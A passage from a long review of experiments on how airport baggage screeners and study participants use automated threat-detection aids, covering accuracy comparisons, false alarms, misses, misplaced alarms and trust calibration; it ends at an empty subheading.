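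Some people argue for keeping a person in every decision so that someone is responsible for it. In the drone experiment by Salatino and colleagues, AI advice made soldiers feel somewhat less responsible, and a screener who never saw the bag can hardly be responsible for it. But a screener who resolves alarms on screen is blamed for errors that a low-quality aid has made likely, and she cannot control how many false alarms it raises. Under a fixed rule, the people who chose the detector, set its threshold and decided which bags to search are responsible. They also decide in advance how much to rely on the aid for every bag, so they first need to know its hit rate and false alarm rate on their own passengers' luggage.

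## Whether the person or the aid is more accurate, and what the person adds

Each of the three views depends on whether the screener or her aid is more accurate on the same bags. Hurrying her into relying on the aid can help only if the aid is more accurate. A rule that makes the aid's alarms final is based on the assumption that her reasons for rejecting them would mostly be bad.

The published figures don't show whether the detectors now entering airports are more accurate than human screeners, because the hit rates for the two come from different weapons in different bags. The Chinese checkpoint data compare detectors and screeners on the same bags, but mostly on finding power banks. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from experiments in which the person and the aid judge the same images.

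### Half of the possible gain

Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments with baggage images in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*. Participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images, sometimes alone and sometimes with an aid that was right on 93% of images and displayed its answer as text. (If its misses and false alarms were equally common, its d′ was about 2.95.) The researchers compared the results with the predictions of several models of joint decision making. The results were closest to the predictions of the least efficient model they considered, in which the person defers to the aid half the time.

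A person who defers to a better aid half the time gains half as much accuracy as she would by always following it. Someone who is right on 80% of bags alone would reach 86.5% this way with an aid that is right on 93%. She would reach 93% by always following the aid, and nearly 94% by making the best use of its advice. If the aid were less accurate than she is, deferring half the time would lower her accuracy by half as much as always following it would. She would also get only half the benefit of any improvement in the aid, so if an airport bought a detector that was four points more accurate, joint accuracy would rise by only two points.

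Performance was similar in all three experiments, although they differed in when the aid's verdict appeared, how certain the target was and how common knives were. Changing when people see advice is therefore probably not enough to make them use it well.

The participants may not have been choosing at random, though. The average would have been the same if half of them had always sided with the aid and the other half never had. The remedies would differ, because the first half would need no help and the second would need convincing that the aid was more accurate than they were.

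People used advice less efficiently in these experiments than in earlier ones with dot patterns. One possible reason is that a person who thinks she sees a knife can point to a particular object, and that judgment may be harder to give up than a general impression that a pattern is more blue than orange.

Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, had people judge dot patterns with an aid that expressed its judgements as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or verbal descriptions. The aid improved people's judgements, but they used it inefficiently in every format.

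People seem to combine their judgements better with each other than with an aid. McCarley (2020) gave participants an aid with a d′ of 3, which also showed how certain its judgements were, and found that they worked with it much less efficiently than pairs of people worked together. Distrust of machines might explain the difference, but so might a habit of giving both opinions equal weight. That habit is close to the best policy for two people, who are usually about equally good at a task, but it reduces accuracy when one partner is much more accurate.

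### Better aids and harder tasks

If people gave advice the same weight whatever its quality, they would fall furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was much more accurate than they were. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested this with 127 people, varying the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid between groups. Participants always fell short, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Zhou's students fit the same pattern, since their advantage over the aid shrank as it improved.

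The coin-flip model predicts these shortfalls, because a better aid and a harder task both widen the gap between the aid's accuracy and the person's:

| Person alone | Aid | Defers half the time | Lost by not always following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 82.5% | 2.5 points |
| 80% | 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| 65% | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

But people do adjust to some extent. In another of Bartlett's studies, participants worked with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time, and they performed closer to the optimum when the aid was less accurate. Bartlett points out that this doesn't show skill, because ignoring a nearly useless aid is close to the best strategy. Our screener can reach at most 80.7% with a 60% accurate aid, and she comes close to that maximum even if she never reads its advice.

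To perform optimally, the screener would have to ignore the poor aid. If she had followed it on half the bags, as the coin-flip model assumes, she would have been far below the optimum. Unless Bartlett's participants were hardly more accurate than the poor aid, they must have given it less weight than the model does. So people seem to rely more on better aids, but the increase is too small.

### Students and professional screeners

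An aid should help novices more than experts because novices have more room to improve. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students. Participants had up to 20 seconds to search each of 265 greyscale images for a gun or knife, and half the images contained one. Half of each group had an aid, which they could turn off or set to frame either the whole bag or the suspect object.

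The paper reports the average d′ and criterion for each group. The other figures below are approximate because they are calculated from those averages. The column for d<sub>a</sub>, the alternative measure that Sterchi and colleagues recommend, uses their value of 0.5 for s.

| | d′ | d<sub>a</sub> | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.15 | 0.69 | 48% | 11% | 68% |
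| Students with the aid | 1.49 | 1.22 | 67% | 15% | 76% |
| Screeners alone | 2.29 | 1.90 | 76% | 6% | 85% |
| Screeners with the aid | 2.33 | 2.10 | 84% | 9% | 87% |

The students gained 0.34 in d′ and the screeners gained almost nothing. The difference between the two gains fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060), and each of the four groups had only 15 people. The screeners' average also includes three people who kept the aid switched off throughout.

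The aid still made a difference for the professionals. Both groups flagged bags more readily when they had it. (The paper's discussion describes the opposite shift, but its own figures show this one.) The screeners' hit rate rose by about eight points and their false alarm rate by about three, a change an airport might well want. Their d<sub>a</sub> rose by about 0.2, which was less than the students' gain.

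The aid never missed a weapon, but it made two kinds of error. It raised false alarms, and it sometimes marked the wrong object in a bag that did contain a weapon. Chavaillaz and colleagues put its reliability at 75%. If the two errors were equally common and together affected a quarter of the images, it flagged every bag with a weapon and a quarter of the harmless ones. Its verdict on whether a weapon was present was then right on 87.5% of images. (The paper also describes 75% as the accuracy of its alarms, which would make it somewhat better.)

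On that reading, the students could have gained 19 points by accepting every verdict from the aid, but they gained eight. That is a little less than half, close to what the coin-flip model predicts. The screeners were already nearly as accurate as the aid, so accepting every verdict would have gained them only about two points, which is what they gained.

The students had more to gain from the aid than the screeners did, but could add much less to its accuracy. The formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* give the highest accuracy each group could have reached with this aid, assuming that their errors were unrelated to its errors. A student who used its advice as well as possible would have been right on about 89% of images, hardly more than the aid alone. A screener who did the same would have been right on about 94%.

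In practice, neither group added anything. The best strategy required knowing that the all-clears were always correct and that about four in five alarms were for bags with a weapon, but the researchers had told participants only that the aid might sometimes fail.

Chavaillaz and colleagues also report that the screeners agreed with 76% of alarms and 96% of all-clears, while the students agreed with 58% and 88%. They suggest that experience made the screeners better judges of the aid's quality. But screeners would agree with the aid more often than students even if both groups ignored it, because screeners find more of the weapons themselves. Based on the error rates of the groups without an aid, screeners who ignored it would have agreed with about 62% of alarms and 94% of all-clears, and students with about 41% and 89%. The alarms therefore raised agreement by a similar amount in both groups,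 but the students apparently ignored the all-clears, even though every all-clear was correct.

### Help with looking and help with deciding

When a real detector draws a box around an object, the screener learns both that something may be wrong and where to look. Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, separated these two kinds of help. The aid for looking put a yellow circle on every image, so the circle did not indicate whether the bag contained a knife. If there was a knife, the circle was usually centred on it, and if not, the circle was placed at random. The aid for deciding put a red frame around the image for "stop" or a green one for "pass".

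Participants from a university community judged 200 images with each aid and 200 alone. Each image stayed on the screen for a quarter of a second to three seconds. The researcher told participants how reliable the aids were, and participants learned after every image whether they had been right.

In the first experiment, both aids were 90% reliable and raised sensitivity (d′). Liechty fitted curves to the results to estimate the d′ participants would reach with unlimited viewing time. The estimates were 2.39 without an aid, 2.62 with the coloured frame and 2.98 with the circle.

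Liechty states in the dissertation's abstract that the circle helped more than the frame, but the evidence for that is weak. Comparing the two directly gave Bayes factors of 0.30 for sensitivity and 0.50 for the estimated limit. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is a difference divided by their probability if there is none, so these values, both below one, lean towards no difference.

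Liechty also notes that people with the circle exceeded the aid's own d′ of 2.56. That comparison doesn't work, because 2.56 is the d′ of the coloured frame. The circle gives no verdict, so it has no d′. People using the frame barely exceeded 2.56. People alone had a d′ of 2.39, and the best use of the frame's advice would have raised it to about 3.2. Without the aid, people were right on about 88% of images. The frame was right on 90%, and the two together on 90% to 91%, when they could have reached 94% to 95%.

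Circling part of the bag's image is still an attractive way to help a screener. It narrows her search and leaves the decision to her, so she has no verdict from the aid to accept or wrongly overrule. But she may neglect the rest of the bag.

The second experiment tested 30 other people with aids that were only 60% reliable. Neither aid helped or did measurable harm. The data were about 12 times more probable if the aids made no difference to sensitivity than if they did. The curve-fitting gave inconclusive evidence of a lower limit with both aids. People probably disregarded most of the frame's advice, because following it on half the images should have lowered their sensitivity a good deal.

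They were unusually well placed to do so because they knew the aid was poor and found out about its errors immediately. A screener at a checkpoint seldom learns whether a bag she passed had a weapon in it.

### The 70% threshold

Liechty's second result conflicts with the often-cited rule that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than none. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, whose method Rein and colleagues explain. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid made performance significantly better, −1 if significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference, except for a few extreme cases, which they scored 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line to the scores, and it crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval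 from 63% to 77%.

The scoring loses a lot of information. Statistical significance depends partly on the number of participants, so a seriously harmful aid in a small study could score the same zero as a harmless one in a large study. The lower half of the line also rests on little evidence. Only five of the 16 studies found any significant harm from automation, and Rein and colleagues dropped three of those because they lacked a direct comparison with unaided performance.

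Their own analysis, which put the break-even point at 65%, used the size of each effect instead. In their equation, the expected benefit, in standard deviations, is

benefit = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in benefits. In one visual search task, an aid that was 67% reliable improved performance by about three standard deviations, while in a drone task, aids that were 64% reliable worsened it by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. A difference of three percentage points in reliability can't plausibly account for that gap. All the comparisons that showed harm involved people flying an aircraft or operating a drone, for whom the aided task was secondary. In the review's only baggage experiment, the aid was 78% reliable and helped on all three measures. The review therefore contains no baggage data from below the reliability threshold that people apply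 to baggage screening.

The break-even point depends on the person's own accuracy, so more data wouldn't produce a fixed number. In the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, the break-even point was about 68% for the students and 85% for the professional screeners. Hügli and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of an explosives detector depended on its reliability and on how well screeners performed without it.

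Accuracy also varies with the task. Liechty's participants had no professional training, yet when they worked alone with enough time, their estimated accuracy was about 88%, higher than that of the certified screeners. They were looking for a single knife they had seen beforehand, while the screeners had to find a variety of guns and knives. So an airport can't compare a detector's accuracy with a single figure for all screeners.

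*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* defines a highly reliable aid as one that is more reliable than the person alone, which is the right comparison. But it then sets a fixed threshold of about 75% reliability, or a d′ of 1.35, below which people would do better to ignore an aid. That threshold would be correct for a person whose own d′ was 1.35.

If reading an aid took no time or effort, someone who used its advice perfectly would never do worse with it than without it, however bad it was, because she could always ignore it. Any threshold below which an aid makes people do worse therefore depends as much on how people use aids as on the aids themselves.

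### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

The largest synthesis of human–AI experiments supports comparing the aid's accuracy with the person's own. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in tasks that involved making decisions, as luggage screening does.

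People and AI together performed better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

The coin-flip model explains only the first of these results. If people always gave the two opinions equal weight, the pair's accuracy would fall between that of the person and the AI, and the pair would do worse than the better one in both cases. People who outperform an AI must be more selective about when they follow it. Perhaps they know the task well enough to recognise some of the AI's errors, and accept its help where they are unsure. The comparison is between studies, so the two sets of experiments may also have used different kinds of task. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so the AI systems in them are old. As detectors improve, the aid will be more accurate than the screener at more checkpoints,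 and that is the situation in which pairs have tended to do worse than the better of the two.

Even when people using a good aid do worse on average than the aid alone, some do as well or better. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a study of face matching, participants used a simulated recognition system that was right on 95% of pairs. Their average accuracy with the system did not exceed 95%, but of about 160 people, 37 matched that figure exactly and another 37 beat it, including 15 who got every pair right.

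People who at least matched the system's accuracy had been 85.7% accurate without it, compared with 79.2% for the rest. But unaided accuracy hardly differed between those who equalled the system and those who beat it. The system made only two errors, so correcting one of them without overturning any correct decisions was enough to beat it. Of the people who equalled the system's score of 95%, eight had corrected both errors but overturned two correct decisions, and another eight had accepted every decision.

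To find out which screeners improve on its aid, an airport would have to test each of them on many more images than this. Even in 400 test bags, a 95% accurate aid would make only about 20 errors for a screener to correct.

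## What false alarms, misses and misplaced alarms do to screeners

Comparing the aid's accuracy with the screener's leaves out what kinds of errors the aid makes. It can raise false alarms, miss prohibited items, or mark a harmless object in a bag that holds a weapon elsewhere. Two equally reliable aids can differ in how often they make each error, so advice to follow the aid more often could help screeners who use one and hurt screeners who use the other.

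### The same aid for younger and older adults

An early luggage experiment used an aid strongly biased towards false alarms. In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003) had 45 young and 45 elderly adults search X-ray images, some alone and others with an aid. The aid flagged 90% of the bags with a target and 25% of the bags without one (a d′ of about 1.96). If one bag in five contains a target, such an aid makes ten false alarms for every miss.

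The aid raised sensitivity only among the younger adults. McCarley and colleagues suggest that the older adults made too little use of its advice. The two groups gave similar estimates of the aid's reliability, so a lower opinion of it doesn't explain this. Neither does the timing of the advice, since giving it before or after the image made little difference to either group. Perhaps the older adults found it harder to combine the advice with their own impression of the bag.

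The group's later paper, *Age and automation interact to influence performance* (Wiegmann, McCarley and colleagues, 2006), again found that the effect of automation depended on age, as its title states. Few working screeners are elderly, so the result has limited practical use at a checkpoint. But it means that an aid's hit rate and false alarm rate alone don't determine its benefit.

### Three explosives detectors

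In their 2020 experiment, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger tested several kinds of poor aid on 122 professional airport screeners. David Hügli describes the experiment in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021). The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, meaning explosive material without the other parts of a bomb. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around suspect areas, and the screeners decided whether to accept each alarm.

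The detector had three versions. The standard version imitated equipment then in use at airports. The low-alarm version had a stricter threshold, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more explosives. The part-time version was the standard detector switched on for only a quarter of the bags, as an airport might do if it chose bags based on passenger and flight risk.

| | Standard | Low-alarm | Part-time |
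|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.92 | 1.90 | 0.84 |
| Reliability | about 80% | about 92% | about 88% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Alarms that screeners accepted | 28% | 48% | 32% |

The d′ and reliability figures are calculated from the other rows. The reliability figures assume that about 9% of the images contained explosives, which fits the published positive predictive values.

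The part-time detector scores higher on reliability than the standard one, although it flags only a quarter as many explosives. Sensitivity is a better measure for ranking the three detectors. Screeners found more explosives with the standard and low-alarm detectors than with the part-time one. Hügli and colleagues concluded that d′ and positive predictive value describe an aid better than accuracy alone.

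Even the more sensitive detectors helped much only where screeners needed help. Screeners were confident about complete bombs and found 79% to 88% of them, whichever detector they had. Those with the part-time detector found about four times the share that it flagged. Screeners were less confident about bare explosives, which are harder to recognise, and the two more sensitive detectors helped them a lot with these.

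### Why screeners ignored correct alarms

The standard detector could have helped more, but screeners rejected about half of its correct alarms on bare explosives and so found fewer of these explosives than it had flagged. CASRA interprets this as a strong cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore true alarms because many earlier alarms were false.

The share of alarms that screeners accepted was close to the share that were correct. The number of false alarms seems to have mattered less. The standard detector raised four times as many false alarms as the part-time one, yet screeners accepted a similar share of alarms from each.

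But acceptance would rise with positive predictive value even if screeners paid no attention to the detector. Suppose a screener ignores it and flags 70% of explosives and 5% of harmless bags. She will agree with about 25% of its alarms if 30% of them are correct, and with about 38% if 50% are. Much of the rise in the table, from around 30% to 48%, could therefore occur without a cry-wolf effect. The rejected alarms on bare explosives are better evidence of that effect, but a screener may have dismissed those alarms because the marked area looked harmless to her, regardless of the detector's earlier performance.

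Screeners accepted correct alarms more often than false ones, and they cleared most of the standard detector's false alarms. They flagged about the same share of harmless bags with each of the three detectors, only slightly more than they did without one.

Seven in ten of the standard detector's alarms were false. The screeners should still have followed the alarms more often, because a miss is much worse than a needless search. This is underreliance, but the false alarms gave them good reason for it.

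Urging screeners to accept more alarms would not remove the false ones. Suppose 90 of 1,000 images contain explosives, half of them complete bombs and half bare explosives. The standard detector raises about 77 correct alarms and 182 false ones. If screeners accept 85% of the correct alarms on complete bombs and half of those on bare explosives, they must also accept about 20 false alarms for their overall acceptance rate to be 28%. Accepting every alarm would let them catch about 25 more explosives, but they would also order about 160 more needless searches, between six and seven for each extra explosive found.

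At an airport, the detector would send about a fifth of all bags to be searched, which CASRA calls impractical, and nearly all of those searches would be needless.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The low-alarm detector gained more acceptance, but it missed 40% of the explosives. Reducing false alarms without increasing misses requires a detector that is better at telling explosives from harmless material. In 2021 CASRA reported that some updated machines had hit rates above 80% with false alarm rates below 10%, and that CT machines might soon bring the false alarm rate below 5%. CASRA thinks an airport could search every flagged bag without hiring more staff if the false alarm rate were 5%.

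### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

Several experiments suggest that people work worse with an aid that raises many false alarms than with an equally reliable one that misses a lot. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting ball centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for system failures. The gauge was hard to read, and its safe range changed on every trial.

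Some students had no aid and some had a perfect one. The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures but also raised an alarm on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The miss-prone aid announced only eight of the 40 failures and never raised a false alarm. Both of these error-prone aids were right on 60% of trials.

Students detected failures with a d′ of 3.03 without an aid, 2.61 with the miss-prone aid (not significantly lower) and 2.04 with the false-alarm-prone aid. False alarms also slowed them down. Students took 0.82 seconds to report a failure without an aid, 0.88 with the miss-prone aid and 1.91 with the false-alarm-prone aid.

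The false-alarm-prone aid had one great virtue, which was that its silence always meant that the system was normal. Students could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alarm. Yet their joystick work was worse than that of students with the perfect aid, even on trials where the aid stayed silent, so they were probably still checking the gauge. (The paper uses "reliance" only for trusting those silences.)

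These students also accepted 35% of the false alarms. They trusted the aid too much when it raised a false alarm and too little when it was correctly silent. Telling them to follow it more would have helped when it was correctly silent, but they would also have accepted more false alarms. Students with the miss-prone aid overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed, because they knew they had to watch the gauge themselves.

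Each group had only about eight students, and a luggage screener has no joystick to attend to. Rice and McCarley tested the question on baggage images in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use* (2011). According to the summary in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), both kinds of error made people follow an aid less, and false alarms reduced compliance significantly more. Part of that difference is probably automatic, because people agree less often with alarms when fewer of them are correct.

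Response times avoid this difficulty. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* describes a later baggage experiment in which participants reported targets faster with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one. A points system encouraged some participants to flag readily, some to flag cautiously and some to do neither. The difference appeared in all three groups, so it doesn't come from people preferring an aid whose bias matches their own.

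Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage than misses because people notice them more. A person who checks a false alarm sees the error at once but may never learn about a miss. If so, an obvious miss should be as damaging as an obvious false alarm. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites an experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which easy misses and easy false alarms had similar effects on trust. But visibility can't be the whole explanation, because false alarms have sometimes put people off an aid more than misses did, even when researchers made both equally noticeable.

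Which object the aid wrongly marks may also affect performance. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues gave 120 students an aid whose false alarms fell either on objects that resembled a weapon or on objects that plainly did not. In the abstract, they report worse performance with the implausible objects but then warn about the negative effect of plausible ones, so it is unclear which kind does more harm. Half the students received an explanation of why the aid might fail, which made them slower and did not improve their detection.

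### Errors that are quick or slow to check

Matzen and colleagues used a task closer to luggage search, and there misses did more harm. Participants looked for a perfect letter T among ten similar shapes on a cloudy background. Without help they were right on 80% of images and found 74% of the targets. In the other experiments a simulated AI model drew a box around each supposed T. One of these, with 587 participants, varied both how often the model was wrong and which errors it made:

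| | Model right on 70% | Model right on 80% | Model right on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy, all errors false alarms | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Participants' accuracy, all errors misses | 83% | 86% | 92% |
| Share of false alarms that participants rejected | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| Share of missed targets that participants found | 48% | 43% | 37% |

Participants did almost as well with a 70% accurate model whose only errors were false alarms as with a 90% accurate model whose only errors were misses. The false-alarm model put a box around every T, so participants needed to inspect only the boxed letter. With the model that missed Ts, an image without a box might still contain one, so participants had to search all ten letters to be sure. Response times suggest that they did look for the unmarked Ts but often failed to find them.

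People using the model found the targets it missed much less often than people without any model found targets in general. These extra misses are overreliance errors, but the model prevented more misses than it caused. The 90% accurate model missed 12 targets. Unaided people would have found about nine of them, while people with the model found four or five. But people with the model found nearly all of the 60 or more targets it marked, roughly 15 more than they would have found alone.

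Matzen and colleagues report that even a model that was right only half the time helped. Its users were right on 87% of images, compared with 80% for unaided participants. Some of that gain may be due to the participants, because the experiment with that model recruited only online workers with a strong record and the unaided experiment did not.

False alarms also seemed to keep people alert, which is nearly the reverse of the cry-wolf effect. With models that were right on 90% of images and made both kinds of error, participants rejected 89% of the false alarms when two-thirds of the errors were false alarms, but only 50% when one-third were. They also found more of the targets the model missed when false alarms were more common (44% against 26%), though that difference was not statistically significant.

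The two findings are compatible if the harm done by false alarms depends on how hard an alarm is to check. A glance at a boxed letter shows whether it is a T, so a false alarm does almost no harm. A marked block of material in an X-ray image may look equally harmless whether or not it is explosive, and a screener who can't check an alarm has to rely on how often such alarms have been right. Misses likewise did little harm in the gauge experiment, where students had one dial to watch, and much more where people had to search a whole picture. Gun detectors may therefore be able to raise more false alarms than explosives detectors before screeners start ignoring them, because a marked gun is easier to recognise than a marked explosive. Nobody seems to have tested this with professional screeners.

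Participants caught more of the model's misses when they were told that the most important thing was to be right about the images without a target. They found between 36% and 51% of the missed targets, compared with 20% to 30% under a general instruction to do well, apparently because they searched images without a box more thoroughly. Warning them that the model might miss targets had no detectable effect. An airport could try a similar instruction, telling screeners to make sure that every bag they pass is harmless, but even 51% is far below the 74% that people found on their own.

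### Alarms in the wrong place

Huegli and colleagues designed their 2025 experiment to isolate the effect of misplaced alarms (miscues). They tested 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99. The screeners viewed 534 images for up to 15 seconds each. Of these images, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife.

All the screeners had an explosives detector that flagged 48 of the bombs, raised 32 wrong alarms and was right on 91% of images. The groups differed only in which bags the wrong alarms fell on. For one group they were all harmless bags, for another they were all bags with a gun or a knife, and for a third they were half of each.

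Knife detection differed by about eight percentage points between the groups. Screeners whose wrong alarms all fell on harmless bags found significantly more knives than either of the other groups. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was less consistent, and bomb detection did not differ significantly. An explosives detector had thus made screeners worse at finding knives, which it was never meant to detect, and this effect was not apparent from its reliability.

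Misplaced alarms may have lowered screeners' hit rate by more than eight points on the bags where they appeared. In the group whose wrong alarms were all misplaced, only 16 of the 32 knife images had a misplaced alarm. If the harm was confined to those images, the hit rate on them fell by about 16 points. The mixed group had only eight such images and did no better, so either the harm per image was greater in that group or something else lowered its results.

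Huegli and colleagues think consistency made the difference. When every wrong alarm was on a bag that contained a weapon, screeners could learn to search the rest of the bag after dismissing the alarm. In the mixed group, they couldn't be sure what a wrong alarm meant. Alternatively, the mixed group may have had slightly weaker screeners, since it also found fewer guns. Comparing how often the same screeners found knives with and without a misplaced alarm would help settle this.

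The most likely explanation is that a screener examines the framed object, decides it is harmless and passes the bag without looking properly at the rest. Huegli and colleagues connect this with research on people who find one item in an image and then overlook another. However, screeners who stopped early should have answered sooner, and response times did not differ detectably between the groups. Perhaps they searched for just as long but spent more of the time on the framed area.

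Other researchers have found larger effects. Huegli and colleagues cite an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which students missed most of the knives when the aid marked the wrong place. Those images were in greyscale, and colour may have made the professionals' search easier. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* describes a fault-detection task in which an AI that missed a fault and highlighted an unaffected area did more harm than the harm from a miss alone and a false alarm alone added together.

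In the letter experiments, misplaced boxes looked less harmful than plain misses, partly because a participant could accept the wrong box, answer "target present" and be counted as correct. Huegli's screeners had to click on the weapon itself. The outcome at a checkpoint could resemble either experiment. Suppose an alarm marks a harmless object in a bag that also contains a knife. If the screener accepts the alarm and officers search the whole bag, they may find the knife. If she correctly judges the marked object harmless and passes the bag, the knife goes through. Following the alarm more often would help in this case, even though the aid marked the wrong object.

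Misplaced alarms are probably much less common at airports than in this experiment. If a detector raises false alarms on 7% of bags, whether or not they contain a knife, then about 7% of bags with knives will have a misplaced alarm. Lowering detection by 16 percentage points on those bags would lower overall knife detection by only about one point. With a false alarm rate of 20%, the loss would be about three points. The harm per bag could be greater in real work, because weapons are so rare that screeners have less reason to keep searching.

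The screeners did not seem to trust the detector less because of misplaced alarms. Their average trust ratings were about three on a seven-point scale in all three groups, with no significant difference. But they accepted fewer wrong alarms when all of those alarms were misplaced, so they had noticed something that their ratings didn't show.

The eye-tracking experiment that CASRA announced in June 2025 could show whether a frame shortens the search or only redirects it. It measured, among other things, how long screeners look at a threat with and without an AI detector's help. A year later, CASRA's *News & Newsletter* listed no results.

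## Whether screeners can tell a good aid from a poor one

If a screener could judge how accurate her aid was, she would follow a good one and ignore a poor one, and nobody would need to hurry her or make her follow a rule. She might know how often the aid is right on average, or she might recognise the particular bags on which it is wrong. Knowing the average helps more. In the earlier comparison of strategies, a screener who knew only that her 95% accurate aid was better than her could reach 95% by always following it, and making the best use of its yes-or-no advice added only half a percentage point.

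Researchers often study this judgement by asking people how much they trust an aid, but the answers can be misleading. In the experiment on misplaced alarms, screeners changed how they treated the alarms while their trust ratings stayed the same.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) measured trust and reliance separately as an aid's accuracy slowly changed. Eighty online participants judged whether a pattern was mostly blue or mostly orange, saw the aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest, in steps of ten percentage points. Every ten trials, participants rated how much they trusted the aid.

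The ratings stayed flat in both groups, but reliance, measured as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer, moved in the right direction. It rose by about two percentage points per step with the improving aid and fell by about three with the declining one. The two trends differed significantly from each other, though neither was significant alone. Someone who is better than chance should never switch to the answer of an aid that performs at chance and should always switch to the answer of a perfect one, but these participants changed their reliance by only 10 to 15 points over the whole range.

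Still, they adjusted even though nobody told them which answers were correct. They probably noticed how often the aid disagreed with them. A screener who is right on 80% of bags will disagree with a 95% accurate aid on 23 bags in 100 and with a 60% accurate one on 44, if her errors are unrelated to the aid's.

Other studies also find a gap between attitudes and behaviour. In *Can I get a second opinion?*, a study of a medical screening task, people's personal traits predicted how much they said they trusted an aid but not how much they used it. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, found that people whose trust matched an aid's changing accuracy were hardly better at the task or at catching the aid's failures. The aid was always 80% to 95% accurate, so many participants may have done best by following it throughout, and noticing the changes would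 then have helped them little.

### Trust before and after using an aid

*Not all trust is created equal* (Merritt and Ilgen, 2008), an X-ray screening study, distinguishes dispositional trust, which a person brings to an aid, from history-based trust, which comes from using it. A master's thesis on a similar task, *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (Drzakowski, 2005), suggests that dispositional trust fades quickly. Drzakowski asked 253 students about their general attitude to automated machines such as cash dispensers. Those with a more favourable attitude trusted the luggage aid slightly more before using it (r = 0.23), but after 20 minutes with the aid, general attitude no longer predicted trust.

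The students searched images of suitcases for guns and knives, which 30% of the suitcases contained. About half of them had an aid that was right on 85% of bags. The others had one that was right on 65% and also showed an error message on about a quarter of bags. Drzakowski told each group how accurate its aid was and gave a one-minute demonstration. Even so, the two groups' average trust before the task differed by only about a third of a point on a five-point scale. (Her table gives the higher average to the group with the poor aid, presumably because its labels are swapped.)

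Drzakowski planned to let all the students choose whether to use the aid for each bag. So few of them used it that she switched it on for every bag in the second half of the sample. The results on using the aid therefore come from 129 students, and the results on checking its advice come from the other 124.

Students who trusted the aid more beforehand used it more (r = 0.30). Liking the aid correlated much more strongly with use (r = 0.61), but Drzakowski measured liking only after the task, partly by asking students how much they agreed that they were glad to have had the option of using it. Students who had used it a lot were bound to agree more. She argues that liking led to use, but the reverse is at least as plausible.

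Among students who had the aid on every bag, those who liked it more caught fewer of its errors (r = −0.38). Those who trusted it more after the task also caught fewer, but trust before the task was not significantly related to how many they caught. Trust may have made people check less carefully, or people may have trusted the aid more afterwards because they had overlooked its errors.

Students may have been sensible to use the aid seldom. The aid took five seconds to scan each bag, and students earned points for every bag they judged correctly within the 20 minutes. Those who used it more scored fewer points (r = −0.23), and heavy users of the poor aid fell further and further behind heavy users of the good one. Airport screeners might also leave an aid unused because it slowed the queue, even if they knew how accurate it was.

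### Catching the aid's errors on particular bags

The students in Drzakowski's study switched the aid on more often for difficult images, where they needed help most. When the aid was on for every bag, they caught its errors mainly on easy images. They were also much more likely to correct a miss than a false alarm on easy images. A weapon in plain view proves that the aid missed something, but nothing in an image proves as clearly that an alarm is false. This difference disappeared on harder images.

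The students' skill at catching the aid's errors may therefore have been little more than skill at finding weapons. A screener who sees the gun will overrule an all-clear whatever she thinks of the aid. If a laptop hides the gun, she has no more reason to doubt the aid on that bag than on any other. To do better, she would need to know which kinds of image the aid gets wrong, such as those showing a blade edge-on, and search those images more carefully.

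### Underrating a good aid

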